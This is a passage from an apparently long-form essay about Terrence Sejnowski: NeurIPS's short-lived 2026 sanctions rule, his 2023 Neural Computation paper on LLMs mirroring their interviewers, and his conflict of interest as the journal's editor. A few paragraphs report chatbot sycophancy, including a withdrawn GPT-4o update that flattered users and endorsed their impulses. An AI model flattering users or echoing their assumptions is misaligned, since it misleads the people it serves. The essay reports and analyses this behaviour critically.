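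On 23 March 2026 the foundation released a handbook for authors which said that US law prevented it from providing services such as peer review to sanctioned institutions. The handbook identified these institutions by linking to OFAC's search tool, which covers the narrower lists as well as the SDN list. Read literally, the rule shut out Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the foundation had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, while Baptista reported that it had previously barred only organisations on the SDN list. Both may be right if the foundation had not spelled out the older ban for authors.

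The China Computer Federation called for a boycott on 25 March. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped funding trips to NeurIPS and said that papers there would no longer count as research outputs for its funding programmes, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to referee papers, and Zador told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

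A Chinese boycott would have hurt the conference. China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

The foundation reversed the rule on 27 March, soon after CAST's boycott became public. In a statement that was still on its home page months later, NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. This explanation is plausible despite the suspicious timing, because the foundation had little to gain from excluding a former sponsor and a wrong link is an easy mistake to make. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, which gives the corrected rule, also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the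 Treasury. That error makes it more believable that the wrong link was a mistake too.

The unsigned statement names nobody. It describes the error as the organisation's and adds that the 2026 organising committee was "particularly saddened to learn" of it. This suggests that the foundation made the mistake, not that year's volunteers, though Lin and Pascanu belong to both groups. Sejnowski appears to have made no public statement about the rule or its reversal. There is no evidence that he wrote the rule, approved it or knew about it beforehand, so it would be wrong to call the decision his.

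The corrected rule still excludes anyone on the SDN list and anyone the foundation reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with someone on it. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least tell people whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption. There is some precedent for asking, since in 2004 OFAC dropped a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran. But that ruling concerned whole countries rather than named individuals and organisations, so it doesn't settle whether the foundation could review a paper from someone on the SDN list.

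The Wire China reported in April that, despite the apology, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers when assessing scientists. A Chinese researcher who had been an area chair said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive. Researchers proposed significantly more NeurIPS workshops than in 2025, but NeurIPS did not break the proposals down by country, so Chinese participation could have fallen despite the increase. The conference went ahead with its plans, and the main meeting was due to open in Sydney on 6 December.

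### The two reversals

The board spent about six months, from April to October 2018, deciding whether to change the conference's name. It polled the attendees and gave its reasons, and its president defended them to reporters, but the decision lasted 25 days. The sanctions link, added to the handbook in 2026, lasted four days. Nobody has described any consultation before it was added, and nobody at the foundation defended it once the protests began.

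It is not surprising that the foundation moved faster in 2026. It could call the rule a mistake and replace a link, whereas in 2018 the board would have had to admit that it had misjudged a question it had studied for months. Timing also mattered. The board changed the name about two weeks before the Montreal conference, where protesters were planning to continue their campaign inside the venue. The sanctions dispute began while the organisers were recruiting reviewers for a May deadline, so they had little time to wait for the anger to subside.

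The critics had no vote in either dispute. They threatened to withhold papers, unpaid reviewing and, in Recursion's case, money. It is hard to say which threat mattered most. The foundation could easily have covered the loss of one sponsor from its reserves, but it had no substitute for thousands of authors and reviewers.

The critics did not get everything they wanted in either dispute. In 2018 the board changed the acronym but kept the full name, and Anandkumar, who had hoped for "a clean slate", called the result a compromise. In 2026 the foundation went back to using the SDN list but remained a California corporation subject to US sanctions law, though some protesters had wanted it to leave the country.

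## Where his papers on large language models appeared

Early in 2023 *Neural Computation*, where Sejnowski has the final say, published a 34-page paper he had written alone about large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. He had publicly posted a preprint, *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, in 2022. People who had interviewed these models disagreed wildly about whether they were intelligent, and Sejnowski suggested that the models might have been reflecting their interviewers.

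He posted the first version of the paper on the public server arXiv on 28 July 2022 and the ninth on 16 November. The journal published the paper almost seven months after the first version, on 17 February 2023, in volume 35, issue 3, pages 309 to 342, according to dblp's *Terrence J. Sejnowski* and his institute's press office.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after the ninth version. But the Salk Institute's press release of 6 March 2023, *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), presents the paper as being about ChatGPT. Further down, it identifies the models as GPT-3, which it calls the parent of ChatGPT, and Google's LaMDA. GPT-3's link to ChatGPT made this a fair way to interest reporters, but the evidence came from older and weaker models. Sejnowski also remarks in the release that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to another neuroscientist,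 but this is an anecdote from after the preprint.

### Three interviews

In the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through a written conversation. In Sejnowski's reverse Turing test, the conversation reveals the judge's intelligence. He got the idea by comparing three interviews, all made public in June 2022.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, conducted one of the interviews with LaMDA. He told it a story about three kindergarten children and their flowers, and LaMDA kept track of which child would feel victorious and which would feel shocked. He wrote in *The Economist* that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, questioned LaMDA about its inner life with a colleague and concluded that it was sentient. Google suspended and later dismissed him.

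The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tried to trip up GPT-3 with nonsensical questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless". The Salk Institute attributed the Channel question to Sejnowski, but he credits it to Hofstadter and Bender in his preprint.

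Each interviewer got answers that resembled his questions. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether this was true, and LaMDA answered yes. Hofstadter and Bender got nonsense answers to nonsense questions. Sejnowski compared the models to the Mirror of Erised in the first Harry Potter book, which shows people what they most desire.

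Some mirroring follows from how LLMs work. They produce text one piece at a time, and the probability of each new piece *w*ₜ depends on all the text before it:

P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

The interviewer's words are part of the earlier text that the model continues. In ordinary writing, a number usually follows a question about a world record, so a number is a likely continuation even when no such record could exist. The model doesn't have to form any opinion of the interviewer to produce one, although the Salk Institute said that in the reverse Turing test the chatbot has to work out how intelligent its interviewer is.

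### How much the conversations can show

Sejnowski's best evidence came from running GPT-3 again with different instructions. When the user first told it to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it gave that reply to the question about walking across the Channel. The instruction probably made the difference, since the model and the question were the same, although GPT-3 picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. This undercuts Hofstadter's conclusion, because GPT-3 could apparently recognise at least some silly questions but by default answered them as if they made sense. Confirming this would require mixing in sensible questions under the same instruction, because a model that replied "nonsense" to everything would also get the Channel question right.

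The original three interviews are much weaker evidence. Besides being different people, the interviewers had different aims and topics, and the only interview with GPT-3 was also the only hostile one. Perhaps LaMDA was better at conversation. Both of the people it impressed worked for the company that built it. Even if someone had ranked the three interviewers by intelligence and found that the models' answers followed the same order, that match would happen by chance one time in six, since three things can be ordered in six ways.

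The word "intelligence" is also a problem. Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for a book about minds, yet he got the most foolish answers of anyone. If GPT-3 was a mirror, it reflected the assumptions in his questions, not his intelligence. Sejnowski could reply that nonsense questions hide the questioner's intelligence, but then the test measures how someone chose to behave in one conversation. It is easier to defend the claim that models reflect what people ask and expect than the claim that they reflect people's intelligence.

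Sejnowski proposed testing his idea by having people rate such conversations, but he reported no results. A good test would need many interviewers of known and varied ability to talk to the same model about the same things. The raters would also have to score the model's replies without seeing the questions, since a clever question can make an answer look better than it is. If the replies to abler interviewers still scored higher, that would give his mirror idea some support.

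GPT-3 and LaMDA are now mainly of historical interest, and newer models do far better in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people talk to a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was which. Three current systems passed when given suitable instructions, meaning that participants did no better than chance at picking out the human. This fits Sejnowski's view that how intelligent a model seems depends greatly on how people prompt it. But Jones and Bergen chose the instructions themselves, so their result does not show that a model adapts to each person it talks to.

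Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, supports that idea better. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Sejnowski had warned two years earlier that chatbots adopt their interviewers' opinions and so strengthen their biases. This part of his argument has held up well, although the cause is partly different. OpenAI blamed the flattery on training that rewarded answers users liked, whereas GPT-3 in its basic form had only learned to continue text.

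### An editor's own submissions

Sejnowski was the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, as the Salk Institute states at the end of its release. Editors often publish in their own journals, particularly in small fields, and the usual remedy is to have someone else decide whether to accept the paper. In *A Short Guide to Ethical Editing* (2016), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises new editors that they should be free to publish in their own journals, but that each journal must have a procedure that keeps peer review independent of the editor who wrote the paper. COPE also recommends publishing a note on how the journal handled the paper, so that readers don't have to take it on trust that the review was independent.

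The Society for Neuroscience gives similar advice in *Editors of Scientific Journals*. An editor with a potential conflict should hand the manuscript to another qualified person, such as a member of the editorial board. The only exception is for signed editorials. The guidance applies to the editor's own papers and to work by the editor's current students and collaborators or by anyone at the same institution. At *Neural Computation*, it would cover any submission from the Salk Institute.

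The Programming Journal's *Ethics and Malpractice* is stricter, barring the editor-in-chief from submitting papers while in the post. According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Editorial conflicts of interest*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors lets editors submit but keeps those with a conflict out of the decision, and some journals have no requirements. It is unclear what rule, if any, *Neural Computation* or MIT Press had for editors' own papers in 2022, or whether either followed the advice of COPE or the Society for Neuroscience.

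It is also unclear who chose the reviewers for Sejnowski's paper and who accepted it. In the preprint he thanks "reviewers" but does not name an editor. The thanks suggest that other specialists had read the paper by mid-November 2022, and some of the nine versions may be revisions that they asked for. We don't know whether Sejnowski stayed out of the process entirely.

Who decided to publish the 2023 paper matters more than it would for most papers, because whether it deserved 34 pages is largely a matter of editorial taste. It is mostly an argument about other people's conversations with LLMs, and it lists seven improvements to the models that Sejnowski drew from the brain. Reviewers have more to test when a paper contains a proof or an experiment, and anyone could try the algorithm in Bell and Sejnowski's 1995 paper on separating mixed sounds. Even an independent editor might have found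 it awkward to refuse the 2023 paper, since an editor-in-chief normally has a say in who sits on the editorial board.

The conflict also comes up regularly. Of the 63 journal articles by Sejnowski that dblp lists for 2010 to 2025, 23 appeared in *Neural Computation*. The true share is smaller, because dblp is a computer science bibliography and leaves out many biology journals. He wrote only one of the 23 alone, the paper on LLMs. A ban like the Programming Journal's would have kept his co-authors on the other 22, many of them presumably junior researchers in his laboratory, from publishing that work in a natural place for it. Delegating the decision avoids this problem, but outsiders can check that it was delegated only if the journal discloses who decided.

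### His other writing on LLMs

Sejnowski published most of his other work on the subject elsewhere. In October 2022 he was one of 27 authors on a preprint about how neuroscience could improve AI, with Anthony Zador as first author. *Nature Communications* published it in 2023 as *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. Zador and his co-authors argued that Turing's test puts too much weight on language and proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like the real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. They judged that no AI system at the time was close to passing. The two papers came out within weeks of each other, and both cast doubt on conversation as a measure of machine intelligence, though for different reasons.

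*Transformers and Cortical Waves*, which Sejnowski wrote with Lyle Muller and the philosopher Patricia Churchland, appeared in *Trends in Neurosciences* in 2024. It is the closest of his later papers to the traditional subject matter of *Neural Computation*. A transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, takes in a whole stretch of text at once and relates each word to the others. The brain receives words one after another, so it needs a way to keep the earlier ones available. Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski suggested that waves of activity travelling across the cortex might do this by turning recent history into a pattern spread out in space.

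MIT Press published his book *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* the same year. *The Memory Paradox* (2025), a preprint with Barbara Oakley and others, warns that people who rely on AI tools to remember things for them may not build up the knowledge they need to think well. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), with Jean-Marc Fellous and others, is about AI and neuroscience in general.

| Date | Work | Venue | Who controlled the venue |
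| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–23 | *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* | arXiv, then *Neural Computation* | Sejnowski as editor-in-chief, though who handled this paper is unknown |
| 2022–23 | *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* | arXiv, then *Nature Communications* | The journal's own editors |
| 2024 | *Transformers and Cortical Waves* | arXiv, then *Trends in Neurosciences* | The journal's own editors |
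| 2024 | *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* | Book | MIT Press |
| 2025 | *The Memory Paradox* | arXiv | arXiv's moderators, who screen papers but do not review them |
| 2026 | *NeuroAI and Beyond* | arXiv | arXiv's moderators |

None of these works appeared at NeurIPS. The most recent NeurIPS paper that dblp lists for Sejnowski, from 2018, describes a method for training networks whose units send brief pulses, as neurons do. Since then he has published at two rival conferences, ICML (2023 and 2024) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (2024). He may have submitted work to NeurIPS that its program chairs rejected, but he evidently did not depend on the conference to publish his ideas about LLMs.

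One of the six works, a paper in Neural Computation, appeared in a venue Sejnowski led. His book probably should not count as a second, since MIT Press decides which books it publishes and he only edits one of its journals. But the paper and the book are the two works he wrote alone, so he set out his personal view of LLMs mainly through a publisher he had worked with since 1989. The paper would very likely have found readers without the journal, because it was already on arXiv. Journal publication gave it a formal place in the literature, and the Salk Institute issued its press release after that, seven months after the preprint.
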